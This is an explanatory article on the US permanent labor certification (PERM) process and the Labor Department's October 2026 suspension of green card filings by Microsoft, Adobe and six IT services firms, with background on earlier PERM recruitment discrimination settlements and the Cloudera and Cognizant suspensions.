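# The US Labor Department's October 2026 suspension of green card filings by Microsoft and seven other technology companies

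## What is the first step toward an employer-sponsored green card?

On October 8, 2026, the US Labor Department said it would not accept new applications for permanent labor certification, or process pending ones, from Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCL Technologies and Capgemini. According to The Korea Times' *US freezes green card applications from Microsoft, major IT firms* (2026), the order is part of a wider visa crackdown that the Trump administration says targets fraud and protects American jobs.

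A green card gives a foreigner lawful permanent residence in the United States. Most people who get one through a job first need permanent labor certification, usually called PERM, from the Labor Department. To grant it, the department must find that no US worker is able, willing, qualified and available to do the work where the job is located, and that hiring the foreigner will not harm the pay or conditions of US workers who do similar work. The legal term "US worker" covers citizens, nationals, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not people on temporary work visas, however long they have lived in the country. *Labor Certification Process for Permanent Employment of Aliens in the United States*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), contains the detailed rules.

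For a software engineer from India who works for a company in Seattle, the path to a green card starts with the visa the engineer already has. The next steps are a wage determination, a round of recruitment, the PERM application, an immigrant petition and a wait for a visa number.

### The H-1B comes first

That visa is most likely an H-1B, a temporary status for skilled workers that ties the holder to an employer and normally runs out after six years. To get it, the company filed a labor condition application with the Labor Department and an H-1B petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). In the labor condition application, the employer promises to pay the prevailing wage for the occupation or what it pays its own comparable staff, whichever is higher. It also promises not to worsen the conditions of its other workers and to tell them about the filing, and it declares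 that no strike or lockout is under way in the occupation.

Most employers can do all this without advertising the job or showing that no American wanted it. Companies with a high share of H-1B workers must attest that they tried to recruit US workers, though the law exempts many of their better-paid or better-qualified hires. So for most H-1B workers, PERM is the first time anyone checks whether a US worker could have the job, and by then the H-1B worker may have been doing it for years. The two programs also run separately. A company that cannot file PERM applications may still be able to file H-1B petitions, as Outlook Business' *Cognizant Caught in Crosshairs as US Freezes Its Green Card Filings* pointed out.

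### The wage and the advertisements

The company first asks the Labor Department for the prevailing wage, the minimum it must pay the worker. This is usually the average pay of similar workers within commuting distance, which the department takes from a government wage survey and matches to the job's skill level. If a union contract covers the job, the contract sets the wage instead. An employer can also submit its own survey if the department accepts the method. The Department of Labor (2026) reported that on October 31 it was processing PERM wage requests from August and had about 43,900 pending, so this stage was taking roughly two to three months.

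The employer must then do a labor market test, recruiting for the job to learn whether a qualified US worker is available. For a job that normally requires a bachelor's degree, the employer must place a 30-day job order with the state workforce agency (the public employment office) and advertise on two different Sundays in the general newspaper that best suits the occupation. If the job requires experience and an advanced degree, an ad in a professional journal can replace one of the Sunday ads.

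On top of that the employer picks three more methods from a list of ten:

- job fairs
- the employer's own website
- another job-search website
- on-campus recruiting
- trade or professional organizations
- private employment firms
- a referral program that rewards employees
- campus placement offices
- local and ethnic newspapers
- radio and television

The company must do all of this recruitment within the 180 days before it files. The job order and the newspaper advertisements must also come at least 30 days before filing, to give people time to respond. For jobs that do not usually need a degree, the job order and the two Sunday advertisements are enough.

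The newspaper advertisements must name the employer, direct applicants to it, and describe the job and its location clearly enough for a reader to recognize the opening. They need not include a salary, but any stated salary cannot be below the prevailing wage or what the engineer gets. The employer must also post a separate notice, which has to include the pay, at the workplace for ten consecutive business days and run it in whatever in-house media it normally uses for such openings. If there is a union, the employer sends notice to the union instead. The notice must also say that anyone may send evidence about the application to the Certifying Officer, the Labor Department official who decides the case.

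The list dates from 2004, and the employer's own website is only one option on it. A company could complete every listed step without putting the job on its careers page by running its two Sunday advertisements, buying a radio spot, sending a notice to a campus placement office and placing an advertisement in a local paper. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026), a client alert from a law firm that represents technology companies in these cases, warns that the Labor Department also expects a good-faith search that resembles the employer's normal hiring. The firm calls a separate recruiting track for PERM jobs a red flag. In October, Vice President JD Vance complained that some companies post ineffective advertisements and then cite a lack of applicants, a practice that could complete the listed steps without meeting the good-faith standard. A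 rule that the department proposed on November 17, 2026, would change the test for every employer.

### Judging the applicants

Suppose six people answer the advertisements for the Seattle job. Only someone who normally considers candidates for similar jobs at the company may review their applications. The engineer and the engineer's lawyer may not take part. The company's lawyer may not either, unless that lawyer normally does the company's hiring for similar jobs. The regulation's stated reason is that someone who stands to gain from the certification cannot represent the interests of the US applicants.

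The company may reject a US worker only for a lawful reason that relates to the job. Even an applicant who lacks a skill counts as qualified if they could learn it during a reasonable period of on-the-job training. If any of the six could do the job in the normally accepted manner, the company cannot reject that person because the engineer is better. The exception is for college and university teachers, where a university can sponsor a foreign professor whom it found more qualified than every US applicant.

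An employer could get around a low bar by writing demanding job requirements, and much of the regulation tries to prevent this. The requirements must be normal for the occupation unless the company can document a business necessity. A foreign-language requirement needs its own justification. The requirements must also be the company's real minimum, which means it cannot have hired people with less training or experience into comparable jobs. If the engineer had two years of experience on joining, the company generally cannot now demand five. It may count experience the engineer gained at the company only if the earlier position was substantially different, with no more than half of the working time spent on the same duties as the job on offer, or if the company can show that training a new person is no longer feasible.

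When the search is over, the company signs a recruitment report that gives the steps it took, the number of people it hired and the number of US workers it rejected, sorted by reason. If one of the six was qualified and available, the application cannot succeed. Nothing in the PERM regulation makes the company hire that applicant or dismiss the engineer. It can wait and test the market again later. (Turning someone away because of their citizenship can break a separate anti-discrimination law, which the Justice Department enforces.)

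### Why someone already has the job

The test usually involves a job that isn't vacant. Employers typically file for people already on their staff, most often on H-1B visas, as Morrison Foerster explains.

Few companies would hold a software job open for as long as a green card takes, so they hire on an H-1B, which is quicker, and start on the green card once they know they want to keep the person. The wage determination takes two to three months and the recruitment at least two more. The Labor Department's processing page put the average analyst review at 300 days in late November 2026, down from the average of 503 days that BAL's *United States DOL PWD and PERM processing times as of March 5* (2026) recorded for February. Even at the faster pace, certification takes well over a year, and the petition and the wait for a visa number come after that.

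The regulation has a rule for measuring job requirements when the foreign worker "already is employed by the employer", so it is lawful and ordinary to advertise a job that the worker already holds. This is awkward for the company, which must swear that the job "has been and is clearly open to any U.S. worker" while a colleague it wants to keep is doing it. If the search finds a qualified U.S. worker, the company can't get the certification. A weak search could come from bad faith or from a manager doing the minimum for a formality, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

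An employer that has laid off workers in the same or a related occupation, in the same commuting area, in the six months before filing must also notify and consider all the potentially qualified US workers among them, and document the results. An occupation is related if most of its essential duties are the same. A layoff is any involuntary separation without cause, whatever the company calls it.

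A company can still file after a layoff. The rule covers only workers it laid off from the same kind of job in the same area within the previous six months. Microsoft, for instance, said in July 2026 that it would cut 4,800 jobs worldwide. If it laid off US software engineers, it would have to contact them when it filed a PERM application for a software engineer in the same area over the next six months, but not when the job was in a city without cuts.

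### Filing, audit and supervised recruitment

After finishing its recruitment, the company files Form ETA-9089. The filing date normally becomes the engineer's priority date, which determines their place in the green card queue.

The form consists mostly of statements the employer makes under penalty of perjury. The employer attests that the job is full-time, permanent and open to any US worker, that the wage meets the prevailing wage, that it has the money to pay that wage, and that it rejected US applicants only for lawful reasons. It does not submit the advertisements, résumés or recruitment report with the form, but keeps the supporting papers for five years in case the department asks for them. Knowingly giving false information on the form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

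When the Department of Labor issued the present rules in 2004, it described the older system, in which an employer filed first with the state agency and then recruited for at least 30 days. Applicants or their résumés were referred to the employer, which had 45 days to report why it had turned people down. Since March 2005, employers have recruited first, on their own, and then sworn to the results. The later checks are important because without them the department is taking the employer's word.

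The department checks applications mainly by auditing some of them, chosen by set criteria or at random. An audited employer has 30 days to submit its documents, and the department can extend that once by up to 30 days. If the employer submits nothing, the department denies the application and the employer loses its right to appeal.

For stricter oversight, the Certifying Officer can order supervised recruitment for a pending application. The officer approves the text of a new advertisement and decides where it runs. Applicants send their résumés to the officer, who forwards them to the employer, so the officer also knows who applied. The employer must then name every US applicant and explain specifically why it did not hire each one. After a failed audit or a material misrepresentation, the officer can require supervised recruitment for the employer's future applications for up to two years.

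The Department of Labor made little use of audits or supervised recruitment in 2026, and in practice it decided nearly all applications on the form alone. *Permanent Employment Program Selected Statistics, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Q3* (2026) show 120,429 applications pending on June 30, with none pending for audit and one in supervised recruitment. These figures cover a single day, so they would miss any audit that began and ended earlier in the year. But the department also gives no average time for audits on its autumn processing page, explaining that such cases make up too small a share of the total.

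### How many applications succeed

The same statistics cover the first nine months of fiscal 2026, which began on October 1, 2025.

| Quarter | Received | Certified | Denied | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 30,757 | 16,199 | 533 | 1,377 |
| January–March 2026 | 24,604 | 39,018 | 1,246 | 1,576 |
| April–June 2026 | 26,873 | 48,811 | 2,100 | 1,690 |
| Total | 82,234 | 104,028 | 3,879 | 4,643 |

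The department certified more applications than it received because it was working through a backlog. It certified 96.4 percent of the 107,907 applications that it either certified or denied. Counting withdrawals as failures lowers the rate to 92.4 percent. Denials rose in the spring from about 3 percent of decisions to about 4 percent.

The 96 percent figure shows only that employers who file a complete application almost always get their certification. It is not the share of searches that found no qualified American. A company that finds one is not supposed to file, so those searches are not counted. The figure also does not prove that the searches were honest, since the department rarely looked at the paperwork behind the form.

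Software developers accounted for 22.6 percent of the certified jobs, followed by computer systems analysts at 4.4 percent. Employers also use PERM for jobs outside technology. Fast food and counter workers ranked third with 2,807 certifications, and meat cutters and landscaping workers were also in the top ten.

### From certification to green card

Certification covers only that worker, job and area, and it does not give the engineer any immigration status. It expires unless the company uses it to file an immigrant petition, Form I-140, within 180 days. In the petition, the company asks USCIS to classify the engineer as eligible for a green card, normally in the second preference category (EB-2, for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability) or the third (EB-3, for skilled workers, other professionals and some unskilled workers).

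After approval, the engineer waits for a visa number. The State Department's *Employment-Based Immigrant Visas* puts the yearly supply at about 140,000 across all employment categories. EB-2 and EB-3 each get 28.6 percent, plus whatever the higher categories leave unused. The two shares total roughly 80,000 visas a year, which must also cover spouses and children. The Labor Department certified 104,028 jobs in nine months, so a queue is bound to form.

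Where a queue forms depends mostly on the applicant's country of birth, because the law also limits each country's share of visas. The State Department's *Visa Bulletin* (2026) lists which priority dates have reached the front each month. In August 2026, EB-2 had no queue for most of the world, had a cutoff of September 1, 2021 for people born in China, and was closed to people born in India, according to WSM Immigration's *August 2026 Employment-Based Visa Bulletin Updates* (2026). India's allotment for the year had run out by late May, and no more EB-2 visas could go to Indian applicants until the next fiscal year, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). In December 2025, when the category was still open to them, their cutoff was May 15, 2013, according to UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* (2025), which means that those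 reaching the front had waited more than twelve years.

Once the priority date comes up, the engineer can apply for permanent residence from inside the country, or for an immigrant visa at a consulate abroad. The green card ends the tie to the employer. According to the American Immigration Council's *Employment-Based Visa Categories in the United States*, its holder can stay even without a job and can apply for citizenship after five years.

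Some workers can skip PERM. It isn't required for the first preference category (EB-1), which covers people of extraordinary ability, outstanding professors and researchers, and managers or executives whom a multinational transfers from abroad. It also isn't required for special immigrants in the fourth category, such as ministers of religion, or investors in the fifth. Within EB-2, an applicant can request a national interest waiver, which removes the need for a job offer and a certification. The Labor Department has already found a shortage of US workers for nurses, physical therapists and certain people of exceptional ability in the sciences or arts, so their employers apply directly to the immigration service without a labor market test. An engineer hired in Seattle who has a good but ordinary record and manages nobody would struggle to qualify for any of these exemptions.

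## What did the Labor Department order on October 8, 2026?

Officials announced the order at a press conference in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. No written version appears to be public, so this section relies on the officials' remarks that day and reporters' accounts of them.

Vice President JD Vance, who chairs the administration's fraud task force (Knott, 2026, *9 Universities Accused of J-1 Visa Fraud*), led the event. Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling announced the suspensions. Anthony D'Esposito, the department's Inspector General (the internal watchdog that investigates fraud in its programs), discussed a separate investigation into nine universities. Attorney General Todd Blanche discussed possible prosecutions.

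### The eight companies

According to IANS's *US suspends green card route for 8 tech firms* (2026), Sonderling said he was suspending Cognizant, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCL Technologies and Capgemini "due to ongoing criminal investigations" that D'Esposito leads. He said he was suspending Microsoft and Adobe because of "multiple active federal investigations". That phrase could cover civil as well as criminal cases, and it does not identify the agencies involved.

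Sonderling did not say what any of the eight companies had done, and IANS reported that the administration released no company-specific findings or details of the alleged violations. Blanche said the Justice Department was investigating companies suspected of favoring foreign workers over Americans, and that criminal prosecutions and civil lawsuits were both possible. Some of these may be the federal investigations of Microsoft and Adobe that Sonderling referred to, but IANS did not report either official connecting them.

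News reports count the companies differently. "Microsoft and seven IT firms" means Microsoft, Adobe (which makes design and document software) and the six IT services companies, which supply engineers to other businesses and run their computer systems. The summary above The Korea Times story lists only seven companies in all, but the story lists eight. Four of the six services companies are Indian (Infosys, Tata, Wipro and HCL). Cognizant was already under suspension when Sonderling named it, so the announcement changed less for it than for the others.

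The list only partly matches the size of the companies' visa programs. It includes Microsoft, which files more PERM applications than any other employer, but omits Amazon and Apple, which had the most and fourth most approved H-1B workers in fiscal 2026. KSL's *The skilled foreign tech workers' green card program under attack from Trump* noted on the day of the order that Meta, Amazon and Google could all still use PERM. Companies competing for the same engineer may therefore differ in whether they can offer a route to a green card.

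Sonderling said the companies had requested almost 3 million foreign workers since 2009 and received over 230,000 H-1B approvals and over 100,000 permanent labor certifications, according to Xinhua's *U.S. VP says 9 universities merit investigation for alleged J-1 visa fraud* (2026). The certifications average roughly 6,000 a year. These totals show that the companies used the programs heavily, which is legal.

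The 3 million figure is harder to interpret because it is about thirteen times the number of H-1B approvals. It may count the positions the companies listed on labor condition applications, which employers file before an H-1B petition. An employer can list a position on an application and never file a petition for it. If so, the figure is a poor measure of how many people the companies tried to bring in.

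### What stopped and what continued

Sonderling said the department would accept no more PERM applications from the eight companies and would stop processing the ones it already had. This applies to the steps toward a green card as follows.

| Step | Position of the eight companies after October 8 |
|---|---|
| H-1B petitions and extensions | Outside the order |
| Prevailing wage request and recruitment | Sonderling did not mention them |
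| New PERM application | The department will not accept it |
| Pending PERM application | The department will not process it |
| Certification already granted | Outside the order |
| Immigrant petition and green card application | Outside the order |

The status of pending applications caused some confusion. A summary above *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026), Reuters' first version of the story, attributed to Sonderling a statement that the government would "reject" new and pending applications, but he is not quoted as saying that. A freeze is much better than a rejection for workers with pending applications, because they would keep their priority dates if the department later resumed work and certified their jobs. After a denial, unless an appeal succeeded, the employer would have to file again and the worker would get a later date.

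Much of what Vance said was about the H-1B, but the order's penalty applies to green cards and leaves the H-1B alone. He said the H-1B program was for "the best of the best", people hired for jobs that companies could not possibly fill with Americans, and accused employers of using it to replace American staff with cheaper foreigners. KLIF's *Trump Team Cuts Eight Employers Off Green-Card Pipeline As H-1B Crackdown Deepens* (2026) notes that the action does not repeal the H-1B, and KSL reports that it does not appear to affect current H-1B holders directly.

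As Sonderling worded it, the suspension also doesn't cover certifications the department granted before October 8. A company that holds one can still use it for an immigrant petition if it files within the usual 180 days. The petition goes to USCIS, a Department of Homeland Security agency that the Labor Secretary does not oversee. Petitions that don't require a certification, such as those in the extraordinary ability category or with a national interest waiver, also go to USCIS.

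Sonderling spoke of applications "involving these companies", which may or may not include those from subsidiaries that file under their own names. Microsoft, for instance, owns LinkedIn and GitHub. Sonderling also didn't say whether the department would keep issuing prevailing wage determinations to the eight companies. If it does, they could keep recruiting, but that would be of little use, because an employer must file within 180 days of its recruitment and the department is not accepting their applications.

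A written order would probably answer these questions. When the department suspended the software company Cloudera in May 2026, it gave the length, 180 days, in the subheading of a news release, *US departments of Labor, Justice announce enforcement actions against Cloudera Inc*. For October 8, no department news release, notice from the Office of Foreign Labor Certification (the branch that runs PERM) or letter to any of the eight employers appears to be public.

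The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OIG Press Releases & Other News* lists an October 9 release on the university investigation but none on the company suspensions. The lack of a release is weak evidence by itself, since the suspensions were Sonderling's decision and Inspector General D'Esposito's office had no particular reason to announce them. The department may also have written to the companies privately.

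### How long, and for what purpose

Asked whether the suspension was temporary or permanent, Vance said it would last "as long as it needs to". According to IANS, he also said the administration could continue it indefinitely but wanted the companies to behave better.

He and Sonderling gave two purposes for the order: to fight fraud and to change how the companies hire. A suspension meant to fight fraud would run until investigators had either made a case against the company or dropped the investigation. If the aim is to change hiring, the end would depend on whether the administration is satisfied. In *U.S. suspends Microsoft, Adobe from green card labor program*, a CNBC story, Haddad (2026) quoted Vance as saying that Microsoft would stay shut out until it showed it was "going to get serious about putting American workers first". None of the coverage of the press conference reports a hiring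 target, a deadline or a procedure for applying to get back in.

Taken literally, Vance's statement means that the suspension could continue even after investigators cleared a company of fraud, if the company still hired too few Americans. Vance may have been speaking loosely, and without a written order it is hard to know whether the suspension depends on fraud or on hiring. Whether the regulations allow a suspension on either basis is a separate question.

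Microsoft got most of Vance's attention. He said no company had abused the system more, and set its 6,000 layoffs in 2025 against 6,300 H-1B visas and nearly 3,000 green cards. The company answered that about 80 percent of its H-1B filings in the last fiscal year were for people already on its staff. (Reuters' first story said Microsoft had not responded, but the agency updated it within hours.)

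President Trump was due to give Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the National Medal of Technology and Innovation later the same day. *U.S. freezes green card applications at Microsoft, Adobe and more* (Sellers, 2026) described the occasion as a White House awards event. Vance seems to have seen no contradiction between supporting Microsoft and denying it the green card filings, since CNBC quoted him as saying the administration would do both and "have a great relationship" with the company.

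### The nine universities

The other announcement that day concerned the J-1, an exchange visa that lets foreigners study, teach or do research in the United States for a limited time. Vance said nine universities merited an investigation for using it to undercut the wages of American graduate students and researchers:

- Arizona State University
- Brown University
- the California Institute of Technology
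- Harvard University
- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- Stanford University
- the University of California, Davis
- the University of Pittsburgh
- Yale University

D'Esposito said his office had already served subpoenas on all nine universities and that the investigation would also look for foreign influence and improper financial relationships in federally funded research. Sonderling's suspensions did not cover the universities, so they can still file PERM applications.

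Vance's main evidence was his claim that the nine universities used J-1 visas at a rate of roughly 61 percent on federally funded grants, compared with a national average of 38 percent. The Harvard Crimson's *Vance Announces Investigation Into Harvard, Eight Other Universities Over Alleged Visa Fraud* (2026) noted that he did not explain the calculation. It isn't clear whether the 61 percent is the share of federally funded projects that employ at least one J-1 holder or the share of researchers on those projects who hold the visa, which would be far more striking. He also said that American graduate students and researchers earn $20,000 more than people on a J-1. That gap could reflect underpayment or differences in the two groups' jobs, fields and seniority.

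Early reports were somewhat muddled here too. Reuters first described the allegation as being about bringing in international students, but its later version referred to exchange-visitor visas, which matches what Vance said. WPXI's *Pitt among 9 universities subpoenaed in federal investigation over alleged visa fraud* (2026), citing an official release, reported that investigators were looking for "misuse and misapplication" in the J-1 program, and described the program as paying out billions in federal research funding. A visa program doesn't pay for research, so the billions are presumably federal grants for the projects that J-1 holders work on.

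The subpoenas may cover more than J-1 visas. Brown told Knott the government had asked for records on "foreign labor programs", which could include the H-1B and PERM. MIT called its subpoena "very broad". Stanford said it complied with visa law and would cooperate, and Arizona State said its hiring complied fully with the law. Harvard confirmed to the Crimson that it had received a subpoena and was reviewing it.

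### The order since October

In early December 2026, eight weeks after the announcement, Microsoft's suspension still appeared to be in force. There was no news that the department had lifted it or that Microsoft had settled or sued. It is less certain whether any of the other seven companies had sued, settled or won a reprieve.

The criminal investigations had produced no announced result either. The Inspector General's list of releases through November 24 has dozens of entries after October 8, mostly about unemployment and pandemic relief fraud, and none of the titles mention any of the eight companies. The list would not show an ongoing investigation, and the Justice Department could announce charges separately.

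The main later development in the PERM program was a rule the department proposed on November 17. *US Department of Labor proposes major updates to PERM program* (Sunil, 2026) reported the plan a day earlier and described stricter recruitment requirements and new protections for American workers. The rule would also apply to the employers that Sonderling left off his list.

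## What enforcement came before it?

The Justice Department had been bringing cases over PERM recruitment for almost six years before Sonderling's announcement. Typically the company paid a penalty, agreed to change how it advertised jobs, and kept sponsoring workers. The Labor Department went further in May 2026 and stopped processing applications from Cloudera, two weeks after the Justice Department sued the company.

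### Facebook and Apple

The Justice Department filed its complaint against Facebook in December 2020. Facebook ordinarily advertised openings on its own website and took applications electronically. The department alleged that Facebook kept advertisements for jobs in a PERM labor market test off the website and told applicants to mail their résumés, and that it had designed this process to deter US workers.

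The Justice Department sued under title 8, section 1324b of the US Code, a 1986 provision that bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status or national origin when they hire, fire or recruit for a fee. The provision protects citizens and other people whose permission to work does not expire, so it does not cover H-1B holders. Morrison Foerster put the penalty for a first offense at $250 to $2,000 for each person harmed, before an inflation adjustment that more than doubles it. The employer may also owe up to two years of back pay, possibly even to people who were deterred from applying.

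A company can complete every PERM step and still violate section 1324b, because liability depends on why the company didn't hire a qualified American.

Immigration lawyers saw a risk that a company could follow the Labor Department's rules and still be accused of discrimination. Mehta (2020), in *DOJ Complaint Against Facebook Chills Ability to Sponsor Workers for Green Cards*, pointed out that the Justice Department had not accused Facebook of violating those rules. The rules require companies to recruit in artificial ways, such as placing Sunday newspaper advertisements that few job seekers read, and the Labor Department's appeals board had said that employers might have to recruit differently from normal. Mehta also argued that a company that copied its normal hiring process could still face a discrimination claim, because PERM requires it to advertise a job that it has no obligation to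 fill.

He was right about the contradiction, and a better application form wouldn't remove it. But no PERM rule required Facebook to ask for paper applications or keep the jobs off its website, and Mehta conceded that Facebook should have done more to bring its two processes together.

Facebook settled in October 2021, agreeing to pay a $4.75 million penalty and up to $9.5 million to eligible victims. The Department of Labor described this as the largest recovery in the provision's 35-year history. Facebook also had to accept electronic applications from US workers and make its PERM recruitment closely match its standard practice.

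Apple's November 2023 settlement was larger, at up to $25 million (LexisNexis, *Apple Pays $25M in Massive PERM Settlement*, 2023). Back pay made up $18.25 million of that (Department of Justice, *Civil Rights Division Oversees a Record $18.25 Million Back-Pay Distribution*), leaving $6.75 million for penalties. According to Kludt's *Avoiding PERM Pitfalls* (2026), both companies faced the same accusation, that their PERM recruitment departed from their standard hiring in ways that put qualified US workers at a disadvantage.

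Both cases began under the first Trump administration and ended under President Biden, whose officials could have dropped them. Because both companies settled, neither case produced a ruling on whether a separate application process for PERM jobs is itself discriminatory.

### The settlements of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Justice Department relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, which began during Trump's first term. By October 20, 2026, the department had reached 15 settlements under the relaunched program.

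Some of these cases were about advertisements that openly excluded Americans. LanceSoft, an IT services provider in Virginia, posted two that were restricted to H-1B holders, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlements and Lawsuits*. Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, also in Virginia, used an AI tool that wrote advertisements limiting jobs to people on certain visas, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with a Company that Used AI-Generated Advertisements*. The sums could be small. One company paid the department $71,916 in penalties, and another, Compunnel, paid it $255,420.

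Settlements over PERM recruitment have been much larger. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $3.2 million, including $2 million in back pay. According to the Department of Justice's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI kept PERM jobs off its careers site, required paper applications by mail, and advertised on the radio late at night. Those radio advertisements may still have counted toward the required recruitment. The case involved fewer than ten positions, so the settlement came to more than $320,000 per job.

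The grocery delivery company Instacart settled for $5 million on October 20, twelve days after the order against the eight companies. Budd (2026) reported in *Delivery Company Pays $5M to Settle Immigration Case* that Instacart too had made applicants for PERM jobs apply by mail while accepting electronic applications for other jobs. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, joined that case and added a claim of national origin discrimination under the Civil Rights Act.

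As the agencies described them, neither settlement barred the company from filing PERM applications. Both require the company to post its PERM jobs on its public careers site, which implies that it will have some. OpenAI and Instacart could thus keep filing after investigators had reached detailed conclusions about their recruitment, while the department suspended Microsoft's and Adobe's filings without publishing any findings.

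Budd reported that the Justice Department has recovered more than $34 million in back pay and $16 million in penalties since it launched the initiative. More than half of the back pay came from Apple.

### Cloudera

The case that led to the first of the 2026 suspensions started with a complaint from one job applicant who got an error message. On January 10, 2025, the Justice Department told Cloudera it was investigating the complaint, and in March it opened a wider investigation. It sued Cloudera on April 28, 2026, in the administrative court that hears section 1324b cases.

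The Department of Justice's *Complaint* concerns at least seven jobs at Cloudera, including product manager and senior staff engineer, with salaries of roughly $180,000 to $294,000. Cloudera normally advertised jobs on its careers site, where applicants could upload a résumé. It left these seven off the site and advertised them on the state job board, in newspapers, in a professional journal and on another job-search website. This typically satisfied the Labor Department's list of recruitment steps. Cloudera told applicants for these jobs to email a résumé to a dedicated address.

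That address rejected every message from outside the company. The department alleged that Cloudera received no outside applications through it from at least March 31, 2024, to at least January 28, 2025, and did nothing to find out why. Cloudera hired no US workers for the seven jobs. It still certified, in the cover letters to its recruitment reports, that it had "conducted good faith recruitment" and found no qualified US worker who was available. The department brought three counts of discrimination, for deterring, failing to consider and failing to hire US workers.

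Cloudera told HR Dive (2026) that the address "was simply not working as intended" and that the government had misunderstood the company's intent. Kludt, whose firm represents employers, also thought the fault could have been an oversight.

The email address could plausibly have failed by mistake. The applicant's error message was a Google Groups notice that listed a group closed to posting as one possible cause, and that setting is easy to get wrong. The period in the complaint also ends 18 days after the department first wrote to Cloudera, which fits the company's later statement that it made changes once it learned of a possible problem. It is harder to explain why nobody at Cloudera wondered, for at least nine months, why such well-paid jobs had brought in no email. Leaving the jobs off the careers site is very unlikely to have been an accident, but that alone doesn't prove that anyone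 meant the address to fail.

On May 12, two weeks after the suit, the Labor Department began a 180-day suspension of processing for all PERM applications filed by or for Cloudera. It said it might extend the suspension, depending on the Justice Department's investigation. It also warned that it would use the same power against any employer, attorney or agent under investigation by a government body for possible fraud or willful misrepresentation in the PERM program. That warning could apply to many more companies than the Justice Department had sued, and it foreshadowed Sonderling's October suspension.

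Once he had suspended the eight companies, people began to look to Cloudera for a clue about how long a suspension might last, as IANS's *Diaspora group urges Trump to 'preserve' PERM green card route* (2026) noted on October 15. The next day the two departments announced a settlement. According to EconoTimes' *Cloudera Agrees to $2 Million Settlement and Two-Year PERM Halt* (2026), Cloudera agreed to:

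- pay $1.4 million to workers whom the Justice Department finds eligible, and $600,000 in penalties
- file no new PERM applications and run no PERM advertisements for 24 months
- hire an independent auditor if it resumes PERM recruitment during the agreement's three-year term
- take in five service members a year through SkillBridge, a military program

Cloudera must also withdraw any outstanding applications that relied on the faulty address and let people apply for PERM jobs online, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudera Must Submit Draft PERM Recruitment Policy Within 90 Days* (2026). The agreement includes no ruling on the allegations, which Cloudera still denies.

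The 180 days ended on November 8, and neither department appears to have announced an extension or an end to the suspension. The settlement already barred new filings by then, so the date could have affected only pending applications that hadn't used the faulty address, if Cloudera had any.

The 24 months run from Cloudera's most recent withdrawal of an application, but the agreement doesn't include that date. If Cloudera still had applications to withdraw after it signed in October 2026, it can't file again until at least the autumn of 2028; if it had already withdrawn them all, it can file sooner. To get out of a six-month suspension, Cloudera accepted a ban about four times as long, which is a discouraging precedent for the eight companies.

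### Cognizant

The next suspension came with far less explanation. On September 8, 2026, Inspector General D'Esposito posted on X that "Cognizant's PERM filings are suspended" and that his office was "on the hunt". He also wrote "Handcuffs await". ThePrint's *US suspends PERM filings by Cognizant, Cloudera* (2026) reported that he had worked with the White House fraud task force, and that the administration had opened a major investigation of H-1B and PERM fraud in July.

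The posts mentioned fraud and threats to American workers, but Outlook Business noted that D'Esposito did not say what Cognizant had done, how many applications the suspension covered or how long it would last. Nobody had named the company in criminal charges. Cognizant also had no public complaint to answer like the one against Cloudera, which specified jobs, dates and an email address. Months earlier, D'Esposito had told people to "stay tuned" in reply to social media posts accusing Cognizant of visa abuse, so he had presumably been watching the company for some time.

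He announced Cloudera's suspension in a separate post as if it were new, although the Labor Department had suspended the company four months earlier. He may have been repeating old news or referring to a further step.

Cognizant had announced the day before that it would hire 1,500 American college graduates. Its use of the H-1B had also fallen. According to ThePrint, it had 3,510 approved petitions as of June 30, 2026, compared with 9,413 in 2020. The 2026 figure covers only nine months of the fiscal year, but at the same pace the full-year total would be about 4,700, or half the 2020 level. Neither the hiring pledge nor the decline in H-1B use kept Cognizant off the list, though neither shows whether its PERM recruitment was honest.

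A month passed before officials gave the public even a general reason, when Sonderling included Cognizant among the companies under criminal investigation.

### The campaign against H-1B employers

These cases overlapped with Project Firewall, a larger initiative the administration launched in September 2025 against employers accused of misusing the H-1B visa. Officials and lawyers have since applied the name to cases about green card recruitment as well. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Lawsuit Against Cloudera Alleges Discrimination Tied to PERM‑Related Hiring Practices* linked the Cloudera suit to the project, and the EEOC counted the Instacart settlement as part of its own Project Firewall work.

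The same month, President Trump signed a proclamation that required a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions. In the first paragraph of its complaint against Cloudera, the Justice Department later quoted the proclamation's claim that employers had exploited temporary visas to replace Americans with lower-paid workers.

Twenty Democratic state attorneys general challenged the $100,000 H-1B fee, and on June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin of the federal court in Massachusetts struck it down nationwide. *Federal Court Strikes Down Trump's $100,000 H‑1B Fee* (Mehta, Zhanatova and Box, 2026) explains his reasoning. Immigration law lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners, and the government argued that requiring a payment is one kind of restriction. Sorokin held that the fee was a tax, which only Congress can authorize. He observed that the government's reading would let a president demand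 a share of a company's equity in return for a visa.

He also faulted the agencies that put the charge into effect. They had skipped the public comment period that a new rule normally requires, and they had not explained why a measure aimed at technology companies should also apply to schools and hospitals.

Employers remained uncertain after the ruling because the government could still appeal or try a different measure. Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits* still described the fee as unsettled in September. Whether employers owed it in early December 2026 is unclear.

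Law360 also reported that the administration had ordered federal agencies that month to scrutinize H-1B employers that had laid off US workers. The order concerned layoffs in general, so it was much broader than the PERM rule, which covers recent layoffs from similar jobs nearby. Vance's reasoning about Microsoft in October was similarly broad.

D'Esposito has since said he expects further suspensions from both the H-1B program and PERM, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration warns of more H-1B, PERM suspensions for universities, companies* (2026). An H-1B suspension would affect a company's hiring sooner than a PERM suspension.

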